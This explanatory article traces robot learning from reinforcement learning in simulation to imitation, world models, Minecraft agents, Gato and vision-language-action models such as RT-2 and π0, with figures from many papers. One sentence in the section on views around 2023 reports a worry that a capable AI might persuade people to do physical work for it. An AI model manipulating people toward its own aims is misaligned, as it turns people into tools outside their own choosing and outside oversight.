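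Acrobatics usually require some human data in the form of motion capture, which records how a performer's body moves. *Learning Terrain-Adaptive Locomotion with Agile Behaviors by Imitating Animals* (2023) used recordings of a Labrador on various terrains and trained a simulated four-legged robot with RL to track the dog's movements. A further stage of training adapted the movements to more kinds of ground. The real robot then climbed stairs at 1.1 metres per second without any training outside the simulator. Humanoid developers often use recordings of people in the same way to teach robots dances, kicks and flips.

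Using RL to teach a robot to imitate a recording of a dog differs from behaviour cloning because the recording contains no motor commands. It shows where the dog's legs were, and the robot has to learn which commands will move its heavier body and different joints in a similar way without falling over. The recording means the robot needs much less exploration, since it is rewarded for getting even slightly closer to the right pose.

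Data on human movement helps less when a robot must do something people seldom do. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) trained a four-fingered hand to turn a large cube, using data on human hand postures. Results improved when the postures only guided exploration, but forcing the hand to move in combinations typical of human hands worked poorly, possibly because turning a large cube requires finger positions that people rarely adopt.

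### Why hands are harder than legs

D'Ambrosio and colleagues write that robotics researchers prefer RL for dynamic control, such as walking, and imitation for most manipulation (handling objects). Several differences between the tasks explain this.

The most obvious difference between flying, walking and handling objects is contact. A racing drone touches only air. A walking robot touches the ground with a few feet, and it can usually correct a bad step with the next one. A hand has to move an object in a particular way through several contacts at once, and a small error in the simulated friction determines whether the object turns or slides. Even contact between a single ball and paddle was hard to simulate. D'Ambrosio and colleagues found that no one setting for the paddle's rubber reproduced both topspin and underspin, so they had to switch settings during training according to the spin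 of the incoming ball.

Soft objects make it harder to move skills from simulation to real robots. Simulators handled soft contact and deformable materials poorly in 2020, according to Lee and colleagues. ANYmal could still walk through mud because it only had to stay upright and keep moving, whatever shape the mud took. But a robot folding a towel has to control the towel's shape, so it can't treat the cloth's bending as a disturbance to resist.

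The variety of objects is another difficulty. One ANYmal controller coped with mud, gravel and stairs, which are all surfaces to push against. A kitchen contains colanders, cling film, jars with stuck lids and hundreds of other things that need different movements. Randomising the mass and friction of a simulated cube gives a robot no practice at opening a jar, so someone has to add the jar to the simulator, with a lid that sticks realistically.

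Rewards are also harder to write for manipulation than for walking. A walking robot can be rewarded for moving at the requested speed without falling, and the simulator measures both exactly. The Rubik's cube had an equally clear goal, which made it an unusually convenient manipulation task. Good handling often depends on how the robot treats the object as well as on the final result. For instance, a robot holding a full glass has to keep it upright without squeezing too hard. *Stable In-hand Manipulation with Finger Specific Multi-agent Shadow Reward* (2023) notes that researchers rarely reward the manner of handling directly, because such rewards are difficult to define and to learn from.

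These obstacles matter less when a robot starts from demonstrations and uses RL only to refine what it has copied. But they help explain why training in simulation hasn't developed for robot hands as it has for legs, despite OpenAI's early work on hands.

### The "blind gymnast" and the case for better simulators

The Global Times article *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that 2,056 robots competed in 51 events at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. The Economist, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times in late 2026, argues that such feats are weak evidence of robots' wider abilities. It cites Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, who calls this the "blind gymnast" problem. Robots quickly learn movements that a simulator reproduces well, but they perform them like a blindfolded gymnast repeating a practised routine, so an unexpected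 kerb or a small child can make them fall.

The table-tennis event at the Games supports Fan's point almost literally. The humanoids had no onboard vision and relied on ten motion-capture cameras mounted around the table, the Global Times reported. They chose their own shots, which Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*, contrasts with demonstrations that follow a programmed sequence. But they could not have played at a table without the cameras.

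ANYmal is a good counterexample because it adapted without vision. When a foot caught on a step, the robot lifted it higher, a reflex that nobody had programmed. Swift used only its own sensors, though on a race course rather than in a cluttered room. The criticism therefore applies best to routines that were rewarded for matching a fixed recording, since their training may have contained nothing unexpected, and less well to policies that had to reach a goal in thousands of different simulated environments.

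Some developers reply that better simulators will solve the problem. If a robot trips over a kerb during its kung-fu routine, they can add random trip hazards to the training environment. The Rubik's cube experiments support this, since training in more varied simulations went with much better results on the real robot hand. However, The Economist considers the approach inherently limited because programmers have to anticipate each kind of hazard.

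Engineers could avoid some of this work by using a learned world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in a scene, given what the robot does. They train it on recordings, so they don't have to write down the physics of a towel. In principle, a robot could then practise by RL in the scenes the model predicts. The Economist reports that the self-driving companies Wayve and Waymo already train their cars with world models, partly to prepare them for outlandish situations.

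Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) report some encouraging evidence for robot arms in *RoboJEPA*. They trained world models of up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on data from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell predictably as they used more computation, and robots that planned with the better models succeeded more often. Models with at least 2 billion parameters also kept the gripper closed after picking something up, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

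But this is only indirect support for using world models as training grounds. Zholus and colleagues used theirs to plan, by comparing the predicted results of different actions with a picture of the goal, and their real-robot tasks were limited to grasping, lifting, and pick-and-place. Training a policy inside a world model is more demanding, because RL can exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a wet glass will stay in a loose grip, the policy may learn to grip loosely.

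As The Economist points out, world models also perform poorly in situations outside their training data, so someone eventually has to collect real-world recordings. The data for RoboJEPA included 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions, or about nine months, whereas the Rubik's cube hand had 13,000 years of simulated practice. A learned simulator may make each recorded hour much more useful.

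## Models trained on human data pull ahead, 2020–2023

OpenAI presented its Rubik's cube hand in October 2019. Within a year, the company had built GPT-3, a far more general system: a language model trained mostly on internet text. Over the next three years, models trained on human data learned to write essays and code, draw pictures and hold conversations, and many researchers stopped seeing RL from scratch as the main way to reach general AI. The disagreement about why these models improved so quickly still affects what people expect of robots.

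### The language scaling laws

Language models began to attract so much money partly because their progress became predictable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text and measured each one's loss. This is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. When the model is large enough that data is the limiting factor, the loss follows a power law:

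L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

where D is the number of tokens in the training data. Multiplying D by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.095, which is 0.80, so ten times the data cuts the loss by about 20%. At 23 billion tokens, the most that Kaplan and colleagues used, the formula gives a loss of 2.09. This corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 12% for the correct token. At 230 billion tokens the loss is 1.68, and the typical probability rises to 19%.

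Similar laws predict that using ten times as many parameters lowers the loss by 16%, and that using ten times the computation, divided optimally between a larger model and more training, lowers it by 11%. These are small gains for tenfold increases, but the trends held over such a wide range that a company could estimate the benefit of a much larger model before paying to train it.

The original formula can't hold at every scale, because it implies that loss eventually approaches zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) explains that later researchers added a constant to the power law, so that extra data reduces only the part of the loss above that constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local fits to experimental results, since the slope can differ across ranges.

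Kaplan and colleagues also found that the better a model predicted the kind of text it was trained on, the better it predicted other collections, such as books and Wikipedia. Its error on those collections was higher by a roughly constant amount. All the collections were text, so the result provides no evidence about games or robots.

The laws were useful because so much text was available. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, according to the newsletter Construction Physics, which also cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text. Developers could therefore use about 1,000 times as much data, which would cut the loss almost in half according to the 2020 formula.

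Image generators benefited from the web in the same way, because people had already published billions of pictures with captions or descriptions. OpenAI's DALL-E, announced in 2021, drew pictures from written prompts, and much better generators reached the public in 2022. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Its developers still used RL, but they started with a pretrained language model that could already write. They then applied RL from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and RL trains it to give the kind they prefer.

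### OpenAI closes its robotics team

OpenAI decided in October 2020 to stop its robotics research. The decision became public in July 2021, when co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the robotics team, mentioned it in *What could make AI conscious?*, a Weights & Biases podcast interview. He said the team had expected to get very far with RL and data it generated itself, but a lack of data was "holding us back". By then he believed pretraining gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points" (he didn't explain the figure), but robotics had no suitable data for pretraining.

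The Rubik's cube hand had 13,000 years of simulated practice, but it lacked broad, ready-made data like the text used to train GPT-3.

Zaremba also pointed to OpenAI's goal of general AI. He still believed in the robotics team's approach, so he thought the team would have continued at a robotics company. He preferred fields with only one or two unsolved problems, and he saw several in robotics, including the high cost of training on video and the difficulty of running a huge model fast enough to control a robot. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat (*OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*) that other approaches, such as RL from human feedback, were leading to faster progress in the company's RL research. VentureBeat suggested that money was also a factor, since robotics is expensive and language models were already earning revenue.

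The closure is good evidence of how one leading laboratory ranked its options in 2020, but weaker evidence of how hard robotics is, because a company can drop a promising project when another looks better.

### Minecraft with human examples

Minecraft is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of learning with and without human data, because researchers tried both on the same task: finding a diamond in a new, randomly generated world. A player has to collect logs, turn them into planks, build a crafting table, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, and then make stone and iron tools before digging deep underground.

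The internet contains a huge amount of Minecraft video, but the videos don't record which keys the player pressed, and behaviour cloning needs those actions. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to recover them, described in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). They paid people to play while software recorded their screens, keypresses and mouse movements, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse-dynamics model. This model infers what the player did at a given moment from the video before and after it. If a tree trunk cracks and then disappears, for instance, the player was probably holding down the attack button.

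Working out a past action is much easier than predicting the next one, because it doesn't require knowing what the player intends to do. The inverse-dynamics model identified keypresses with 90.6% accuracy. Further tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings would have been enough, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of that much at about $2,000. They estimated that paying people to record as much play as they found online would have cost millions.

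They then searched the web for Minecraft videos, found about 270,000 hours and kept 70,000 after filtering out unsuitable footage. The inverse-dynamics model labelled the remaining footage, equal to eight years of play, with actions. A network with 500 million parameters learned from the labelled footage by ordinary behaviour cloning.

The imitator could chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and make simple items, but it was far worse than the people it copied. It averaged 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. More data helped. Models made crafting tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of data. After further training on recordings of people building houses, only the model with the full 70,000 hours, which was also the largest model, made stone tools. But unlike in language, a lower loss didn't reliably mean better performance.

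The last stage was RL, with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Its results depended heavily on where training started:

- **From random settings**, the agent earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.
- **From the imitator**, it got as far as mining iron ore and making furnaces, but couldn't smelt the iron.
- **From an imitator given extra training on videos of the early game**, it found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute attempts and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.

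Experienced players trying to make the pickaxe found diamonds in 15% of ten-minute attempts and finished the pickaxe in 12%. The agent matched them at finding diamonds but did much worse at making the pickaxe.

The difficulty of collecting a first log in Minecraft shows why RL from scratch failed. An agent already facing a tree has to hold the attack button for 60 consecutive actions. If it presses the button at random half the time, its chance of success is one in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. A policy that has copied people chopping down trees avoids this problem.

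Baker and colleagues also penalised the agent during RL for departing from the imitated policy, as DeepMind had done with AlphaStar. Without the penalty, it learned to make crafting tables but got no further, probably because it forgot later skills before it could earn rewards for them.

The agent still needed practice after training on human examples. Its RL stage used about 14 billion frames, which is 22 years of play at 20 frames per second and almost three times as much play as the human examples contained.

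### Minecraft without human examples

Less than a year later, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, reported that their agent DreamerV3 had found diamonds with no human data. DreamerV3 learns a world model and practises inside it. Its training has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The agent plays the game and stores what happens. The world model learns to compress each image into a short code and, given an action, to predict the next code and reward.
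2. Starting from stored situations, the world model generates short imagined sequences, in which a network called the actor chooses the actions.
3. A network called the critic learns to estimate the total future reward from each imagined situation. RL then makes the actor more likely to choose actions that turn out better than the critic expected.

Each imagined sequence lasts only about 15 steps, or three quarters of a second in Minecraft, so the critic has to account for everything after that. Working backwards through the sequence, the program calculates the value of each step as

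reward + 0.997 × (5% of the critic's estimate + 95% of the value calculated for the next step)

This lets the agent learn that chopping a tree is worthwhile even if the reward comes much later. The agent also gets far more training from each step it plays. For every new step in Minecraft, DreamerV3 trains on 32 stored steps and imagines about 15 steps from each, so it practises on roughly 480 imagined steps for each real one.

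DreamerV3 found at least one diamond within 100 million steps in all ten training runs. Hafner and colleagues equate this with about 100 days in the game, though at their stated rate of 20 steps per second it is 58 days. Three other RL algorithms, which also learned without human data, never found a diamond in the same number of steps. The researchers had tuned two of them for Minecraft but ran DreamerV3 with its default settings.

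| | VPT | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | 1,962 labelled hours and 70,000 hours of video | None |
| Practice in the game | 22 years | 58 days |
| Controls | Ordinary keyboard and mouse | Simplified |
| Length of an attempt | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
| Attempts that yielded a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% |

DreamerV3 needed about 1/140 as much practice as VPT, but by the end of training it found a diamond in only one attempt in 250. It also had easier controls. It could craft an item with a single command, whereas VPT had to open a menu and drag the ingredients into place with the mouse. Hafner and colleagues also changed how mining worked, because an agent exploring at random struggles to keep a button pressed, the same problem that had stopped RL from scratch in the VPT experiments.

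DreamerV3 shows that an agent can learn a long chain of skills without human examples if its controls let it find the first few steps by chance and it gets a reward for each new item. VPT shows how much human examples help when the controls are harder. Neither result shows how DreamerV3 would have performed with VPT's controls.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, used an ordinary keyboard and mouse, but it learned from human data. It was the first agent to get diamonds without playing the game during training (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). According to an updated survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it learned its world model from about 2,500 hours of human play from the VPT project. It then learned to imitate the players by behaviour cloning, and finally improved by RL inside the world model. Hafner and colleagues report that it did substantially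 better than VPT's imitation-only agent while using a hundredth of the data.

They chose this test partly because running a half-trained robot in the real world can be slow and unsafe. Dreamer 4 suggests that recordings can replace much of the practice as well as the early exploration, at least in a game. The survey compares Dreamer 4's training to that of language models, which also learn from a large body of human data before improving through RL.

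VPT's videos were so useful partly because the people in them and the agent used the same controls, a keyboard and mouse, so the inverse-dynamics model could recover commands that the agent could use. Robots lack this advantage. A video of someone washing a glass shows a human hand and contains no motor commands for a robot's gripper.

### Gato, one network for text, games and a robot arm

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, applied the language-model method to 604 tasks, where VPT had applied it to one game. Its agent, Gato, was a single network with 1.2 billion parameters that could chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

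Gato converts all its data into tokens. Words become tokens as in a language model, while a continuous quantity, such as the speed of a robot's joint, becomes one of 1,024 values. The network learns, without using RL, to predict the next token when that token is text or an action. Most of its demonstrations of games and simulated robots came from specialist agents that had learned by RL, so Gato imitated people mainly in its text and image tasks, which made up about 15% of its training.

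On more than 450 of the 604 tasks, Gato scored at least halfway between a random policy and the specialist it had copied. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44, so sharing one network among many tasks reduced Atari performance. Reed and colleagues thought a larger network might reduce this loss, but they had kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time.

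*A Generalist Agent* also tested whether training on one kind of data helps with another. The researchers kept four tasks out of the training data and trained smaller, 364-million-parameter versions of Gato on everything else, on related control tasks only, or on text and images only. They then trained each version on a few demonstrations of each held-out task and compared it with a network trained from scratch.

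Training on text and images helped on only one of the four tasks, collecting apples in a 3D maze, perhaps because the maze looks somewhat like a photograph. It made no difference to balancing a pole on a cart, and it made a simulated robot arm worse at an assembly task. In the Atari game Boxing, the network that started from scratch seemed to do best. Training on the full mixture gave the best results on the pole and assembly tasks, but most of that benefit came from other control data.

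The result on a real robot arm was much more impressive. In under three hours, Reed and colleagues recorded 500 demonstrations of a new task, stacking a blue block on a green one. After further training on these and some simulated demonstrations, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. But Gato had already seen hundreds of thousands of episodes of a robot stacking red blocks on blue ones. The result shows that practice at one stacking task helps with another, but it provides little evidence about whether training on text helps a robot.

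*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from using one network for many tasks, but expected unified models to keep advancing. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) took a model pretrained on text and images and trained it on games, robot tasks and computer use. The resulting agent picked up objects in 83% of attempts in simulated rooms it had never seen. Imitation alone rarely taught it to recover from its own mistakes, so errors still compounded.

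### How people read the split at the time

By 2023, almost everyone agreed that language models had moved ahead of robots, but they disagreed about whether this was a reason to expect fast progress in robotics too.

Some people thought the progress in text would carry over to other domains. In a 2020 essay that Construction Physics quotes, the writer Gwern Branwen described the hypothesis that intelligence comes from simple learning algorithms "applied to diverse experiences" at sufficient scale. If so, text was just the first domain to reach that scale. Reed and colleagues similarly hypothesised in 2022 that more data, computation and parameters could extend an agent like Gato "towards covering any task, behavior and embodiment of interest". They also pointed out that general methods that make good use of computation have tended to overtake specialised ones eventually.

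Others put the success of language models down to the data. Zaremba said in 2021 that OpenAI made great progress wherever it had data, and that robotics didn't have enough. Hafner and colleagues objected in 2023 that Gato's method "is only applicable when expert data is available". Baker and colleagues were optimistic about using VPT in other domains, but only those with "a large amount of freely available unlabeled data". Their example was using a computer, where an agent would again have the same keyboard and mouse as the people it copied.

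The two sides disagreed less than it sounds. Reed and colleagues' proposed approach included more data, and Zaremba didn't think robots would always lag. He said the situation could change if there were a natural way to collect a lot of robot data, or if video models became as powerful as the text models of the time. Using such video models would be a form of knowledge transfer, since a model that understood video well should be easier to train to handle objects.

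People also disagreed about what slow progress in robotics implied for AI in general. Sceptics took it as a sign that general AI was far off. Some people who worried about the dangers of general AI replied that robots were largely irrelevant, because they expected the danger to come from reasoning and planning, and a system good at those might persuade people to do physical work for it.

In robotics, the main disagreement was over whether a better pretrained model would improve a robot without new demonstrations. Gato's results gave little support for this kind of transfer, but its networks were small and only four tasks were held out. RT-2, a Google robot controller built on a pretrained vision-language model, provided a more direct test in 2023.

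## Language models adapted to move robots, 2022–2025

A vision-language model takes in images and text and outputs text. Given a photograph of a kitchen counter and the question "What is beside the sink?", it might output "a blue plate". A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually starts as a vision-language model. Developers then train it on robot demonstrations so that it outputs movements as well as words. They hope that what the model learned from web data will carry over to controlling the robot.

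Experiments between 2022 and 2025 supported the hope that language models' abilities would carry over to robots for recognising objects and following unfamiliar instructions, but not for making new movements. Newer models have since done better, especially on new tasks. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report that a robot folded a T-shirt although it had never trained on folding laundry.

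### RT-1 and its 130,000 demonstrations

RT-2 used the robot data collected for Google's RT-1, which was also its main point of comparison. To train RT-1, Google recorded about 130,000 human demonstrations with 13 robots over 17 months, as Brohan, Brown and colleagues report in *RT-1* (2022). Each demonstration came with one of 744 written instructions. All but nine of these instructions combined one of eight basic skills with various objects, and 337 had the form "move X near Y".

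RT-1, a model with 35 million parameters trained by behaviour cloning, issues three commands per second. It succeeded 97% of the time on instructions from its training data and 76% on 21 new ones, which only recombined familiar skills and objects. For instance, the robot might have to pick up an apple after training on apples and on picking things up, but never on picking up apples. It succeeded 59% of the time against unfamiliar backgrounds, such as a new kitchen or a patterned tablecloth.

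The variety of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Brohan and colleagues removed a quarter of the tasks, which made up only 3% of the data, RT-1's average score on tests of generalisation fell from 73% to 54%. Removing about half the data while keeping every task lowered the score by a similar amount, to 50%. A robotics team can get more demonstrations of a task by repeating it, but more variety requires new objects, rooms and tasks. Google therefore tried to use the web, which already contains enormous variety.

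### One instruction's path through RT-2

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, took vision-language models with up to 55 billion parameters and trained them on RT-1's demonstrations mixed with web data. Consider the instruction "move coke can near 3", given to a robot facing a table with several numbers on it. The robot data contained many examples of moving one thing near another, but none with a number as the destination. RT-2 handles the instruction as follows:

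1. A vision network divides the camera image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, which the language network can process much like a word.
2. The software turns the instruction into a question about what action the robot should take, and splits the question into tokens.
3. The language network processes the image and the question together and predicts the next token. The software allows only tokens that stand for actions.
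4. The network outputs eight whole numbers, one after another, such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The first marks whether the task is finished, the next three set how far the gripper moves in each direction, three more set its rotation, and the last sets how far it opens.
5. The software converts these numbers into a physical movement. The robot moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats.

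Each number except the finish marker stands for one of 256 equal steps across a range. If sideways movement ranged from −5 to +5 cm (an invented figure), each step would be about 0.4 mm, and 128 would mean almost no movement. This encoding lets RT-2, like Gato, learn actions the same way it learns text.

The largest RT-2 model succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts at this instruction and two similar ones, compared with 4 of 15 for RT-1. Even with so few attempts, the difference is too large to be luck.

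The main drawback of the 55-billion-parameter model was its slowness. It was too big for a robot's own computer, so it ran on remote chips and issued one to three commands per second. A glass that slides off a 90 cm counter hits the floor in 0.43 seconds, possibly before the next command arrives.

### How much web pretraining helped RT-2

The table compares success rates for RT-1 and the largest RT-2 model.

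| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the robot data | 92% | 91% |
| New objects, backgrounds and surroundings | 32% | 62% |
| Symbols, such as "near 3" | 16% | 82% |
| Reasoning, such as "move apple to cup with same color" | 16% | 46% |
| Recognising people, such as celebrities | 20% | 53% |

RT-2 did no better than RT-1 on tasks the robots had practised, but far better when an instruction required knowledge from outside the robot data. It also had about 1,600 times as many parameters, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from web data and how much from size.

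Brohan and colleagues therefore trained a 5-billion-parameter version in three ways and ran each result on the tests in the table's second row. The model averaged 9% when it started from random settings, 42% when it started from the pretrained model and trained only on robot data, and 44% when that training also included web data.

The jump from 9% to 44% probably overstates the value of web knowledge. RT-1 scored 32% on the same tests with a tiny network, so training a large network from scratch seems to have been a poor use of the 130,000 demonstrations. Replacing RT-1 with the pretrained 5-billion-parameter model would have raised the score by 12 percentage points, not 35. Even that comparison is imperfect, because RT-1 itself used a pretrained image network and sentence encoder. Web pretraining helped partly by making a large network usable with so little robot data.

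Keeping web data in the training data raised the 55-billion-parameter model's score from 52% to 63%. Brohan and colleagues think this is because the model forgets less of what it learned earlier. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments, freezing a model's vision network and the lower half of its language layers during robot training improved later performance on a simulated benchmark by 3.7%.

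### Fast, continuous movement with π0

Folding laundry requires faster and finer control than moving a can. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence built for such tasks. It uses action chunking, with 50 commands per chunk, and can send a robot up to 50 commands per second. For a robot with 18 controls, a chunk contains 900 numbers, which RT-2's method would have to produce one at a time.

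π0 instead generates the whole chunk together by flow matching, a method that also works well for images and video. During training, the program takes a recorded chunk A, draws random noise ε of the same size, and mixes them:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

where τ is between 0 and 1. The network receives this mixture, the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. It learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement, by minimising the squared error. (Black and colleagues print this difference with the opposite sign, but their method for generating movements needs this one.)

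To control the robot, the program starts with pure noise and applies the following update ten times:

new chunk = current chunk + 0.1 × predicted direction

Suppose the recorded value of one command is 10 and the noise is −2. The mixture at τ = 0.5 is 4, and the correct direction is 10 − (−2) = 12. Following that direction for the remaining half of the path gives 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 10, the recorded value.

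A network could also predict the command directly, but that works badly when people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reached 10 cm to the left of a glass and half reached 10 cm to the right, a network that minimises the squared error of its command will aim for the average, which is the glass itself, and knock it over. With flow matching, noise that starts slightly to the right ends up near 10 cm to the right, because most of the training examples that resemble it went that way. RT-2 can represent the same choice by giving the tokens for each side a 50% probability, but generating tokens is slower than flow matching.

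Most of π0 is a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. A separate network of 300 million parameters, the "action expert", carries out the ten updates. The program stores the larger network's results from processing the images and instruction and reuses them at each update. Predicting actions in chunks saves further computation because the robot needs fewer predictions, but the robot reacts later if something slips during a chunk.

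*Beyond Data Scaling* compared discrete and continuous actions using the same vision-language model. The model learned roughly how to act from discrete tokens, but it performed much better on a simulated benchmark with continuous outputs, apparently because tokens lose fine detail about timing and distance.

### Tests of π0

Physical Intelligence trained π0 on over 10,000 hours of robot data, including recordings of 68 tasks on seven of its own robot set-ups. Over ten attempts at each task, π0 was almost perfect at folding a flat T-shirt and clearing an easy table.

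Black and colleagues also built a smaller version, with 470 million parameters and no web pretraining. It did worse at these tasks, and much worse at following step-by-step instructions, such as which object to pick up next. They say they couldn't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of size, because a larger model is difficult to train without pretraining.

However, this small model beat OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA pretrained on web data, after both had trained on the same robot data. OpenVLA predicted one command at a time and wasn't designed for fast control. For these tasks, how a model produced movements seems to have mattered more than whether it had learned from the web.

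Robot pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a new task. One test was to open a microwave, put a plastic container inside and close the door. After an hour of demonstrations, π0 did significantly better than models without its robot pretraining, but after five hours it did only about as well as they did. Even after pretraining, some harder tasks, such as folding laundry from a crumpled pile, needed much more, and the most complex tasks used 100 hours or more.

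### Data from other robots

To get around the shortage of robot data, researchers tried to share it between different robots. An early test used 209,000 successful grasps by Kuka industrial arms, which had learned to pick objects out of a bin by RL. Brohan and colleagues trained RT-1 on different combinations of data and tested it at bin-picking on Google's own robot:

- Kuka data alone gave 0% success.
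- Data from Google's robot alone gave 22%.
- Both together gave 39%, with a loss of only 2 percentage points on the robot's usual tasks.

The Kuka arm had a different shape and different controls from the model's robot, so the Kuka recordings helped only when the model also had data showing how its robot moved.

*Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a collaboration among 21 institutions, extended this idea by combining more than a million recorded robot attempts from 22 kinds of robot. The dataset was public, so other developers could add it to their own data. Open X-Embodiment and other public datasets made up 9.1% of π0's training mix.

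### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

Most tests of VLAs used rooms similar to those in the training data. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, tested a successor to π0 in three homes that were not in its training data. That data included about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in around 100 other homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including other robots, web images with captions or questions, and descriptions of the next step in a chore.

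Given the instruction "place the dishes in the sink", π0.5 first writes a smaller instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and then uses the same model to generate a chunk of movement for that step. Training starts with action tokens, because this is faster, and adds flow matching later.

In the three homes, the robots put dishes in sinks, items in drawers and clothes in laundry baskets, with ten attempts at each task. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50%. Black and colleagues report consistent success on tasks lasting two to five minutes, and say the model can clean a whole kitchen or bedroom in 10 to 15 minutes.

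Physical Intelligence trained versions of π0.5 on data from 3 to 104 locations and tested them in mock homes. Performance generally improved with more locations. The model trained on 104 did about as well as one whose training data included the test homes, so the unfamiliar setting made little difference. But the tests used familiar chores and don't show that π0.5 could learn a new one without demonstrations.

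Black and colleagues also found that the model did significantly worse at chores when trained without data from other kinds of robot. Leaving out web data made no statistically significant difference to its performance on chores, but made it significantly worse at picking up kinds of objects absent from its robot data.

Every version of π0.5 started from a vision-language model already trained on web data. The experiment therefore measured only the benefit of continuing to train on web data, and its results don't imply that such data is useless for chores.

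### New instructions, old movements

In these experiments, web data fairly consistently helped the models recognize things, but the movements came from robot data. RT-2 could find a number or a celebrity's picture on a table because its vision-language model had learned about them from the web. Web data also helped π0.5 with unfamiliar objects.

Brohan and colleagues write that even with RT-2's web pretraining, "the robot does not acquire any ability to perform new motions". RT-2 was poor at gripping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding. In another experiment, it correctly moved to a pen it was meant to push, but the pen rolled off the table. The demonstrations had involved only a small set of blocks, so the model had no examples of how a pen rolls.

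The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert drew the same distinction in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* (2023), where he wrote that learning from sources such as video had so far helped with "what should I try and do, not how do I do it". He also thought that moving to a new environment was much harder for a robot than changing languages for a language model. π0.5 is evidence against that view, at least for simple chores with plenty of varied training data.

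Two things could explain why web pretraining didn't produce new movements. One is that captions and questions about pictures contain almost no information about how hard to grip or when to let go. The other, which Brohan and colleagues favour, is that the robot data covered too few skills. If they are right, a VLA trained on many more movements might combine them in new ways, much as RT-1 combined familiar skills and objects. They also suggest that robots could learn new skills from videos of people.

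By 2025, this hadn't happened to any great extent. Ai and colleagues write that earlier VLAs had limited ability to recombine skills and, without extra training for a specific task, often struggled to carry out even instructions they had trained on. They had a reason to stress these weaknesses because they were presenting a newer model, but they also work for the company that built π0 and π0.5.

A better vision-language model should help a robot loading a dishwasher recognise a colander and choose the correct rack, but it may not help the robot hold the colander when it is wet. How much the robot improves depends on which of these tasks caused most of its failures.

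### Why success rates from different papers can't be compared

Developers tested RT-1, RT-2 and π0 themselves on tasks they chose, usually with their own robots, so RT-1's 97%, RT-2's 62% and π0's near-perfect score for folding T-shirts are not a reliable record of progress. Even the same model can get quite different scores in different tests. Brohan and colleagues reported in 2022 that RT-1 succeeded 59% of the time against new backgrounds. In 2023, Brohan and colleagues reported that it succeeded 71% of the time on an easy set of new-background tests and 9% of the time on a hard set.

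Tests also differ in how they score partly finished tasks. A robot that puts nine of ten dishes in the sink gets about 90% under π0.5's scoring system, but 0% on a test that counts only finished tasks.

The number of attempts is often small because someone has to reset the objects each time. If one robot succeeds in eight of ten attempts and another in six, the first robot's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, and the second's from 26% to 88%, so the result is very weak evidence that the first robot is better.

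Comparisons within a paper are more informative than comparisons between papers, because the models can use the same robot and data, but they can still favour the developers' own model. To compare Gato with RT-1, Google trained a version of Gato with 37 million parameters instead of the original 1.2 billion, so it could run fast enough on the robot. This was a fair test of small models, but it doesn't show how the full-sized Gato would have done with the same data.

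Simulated benchmarks test every model on the same robot and tasks, but some are much harder than others. The model in *Beyond Data Scaling* succeeded 92.5% of the time on RoboTwin 2.0 and 7.6% on a newer benchmark, RoboDojo, where it still ranked sixth out of 35.

*RoboArena* (2025) proposes a way to make tests on physical robots more comparable. Evaluators run two policies on the same task in the same place and compare them, so neither benefits from an easier setting. The tasks can vary between evaluations, and many such comparisons can be combined into an overall ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from individual games.

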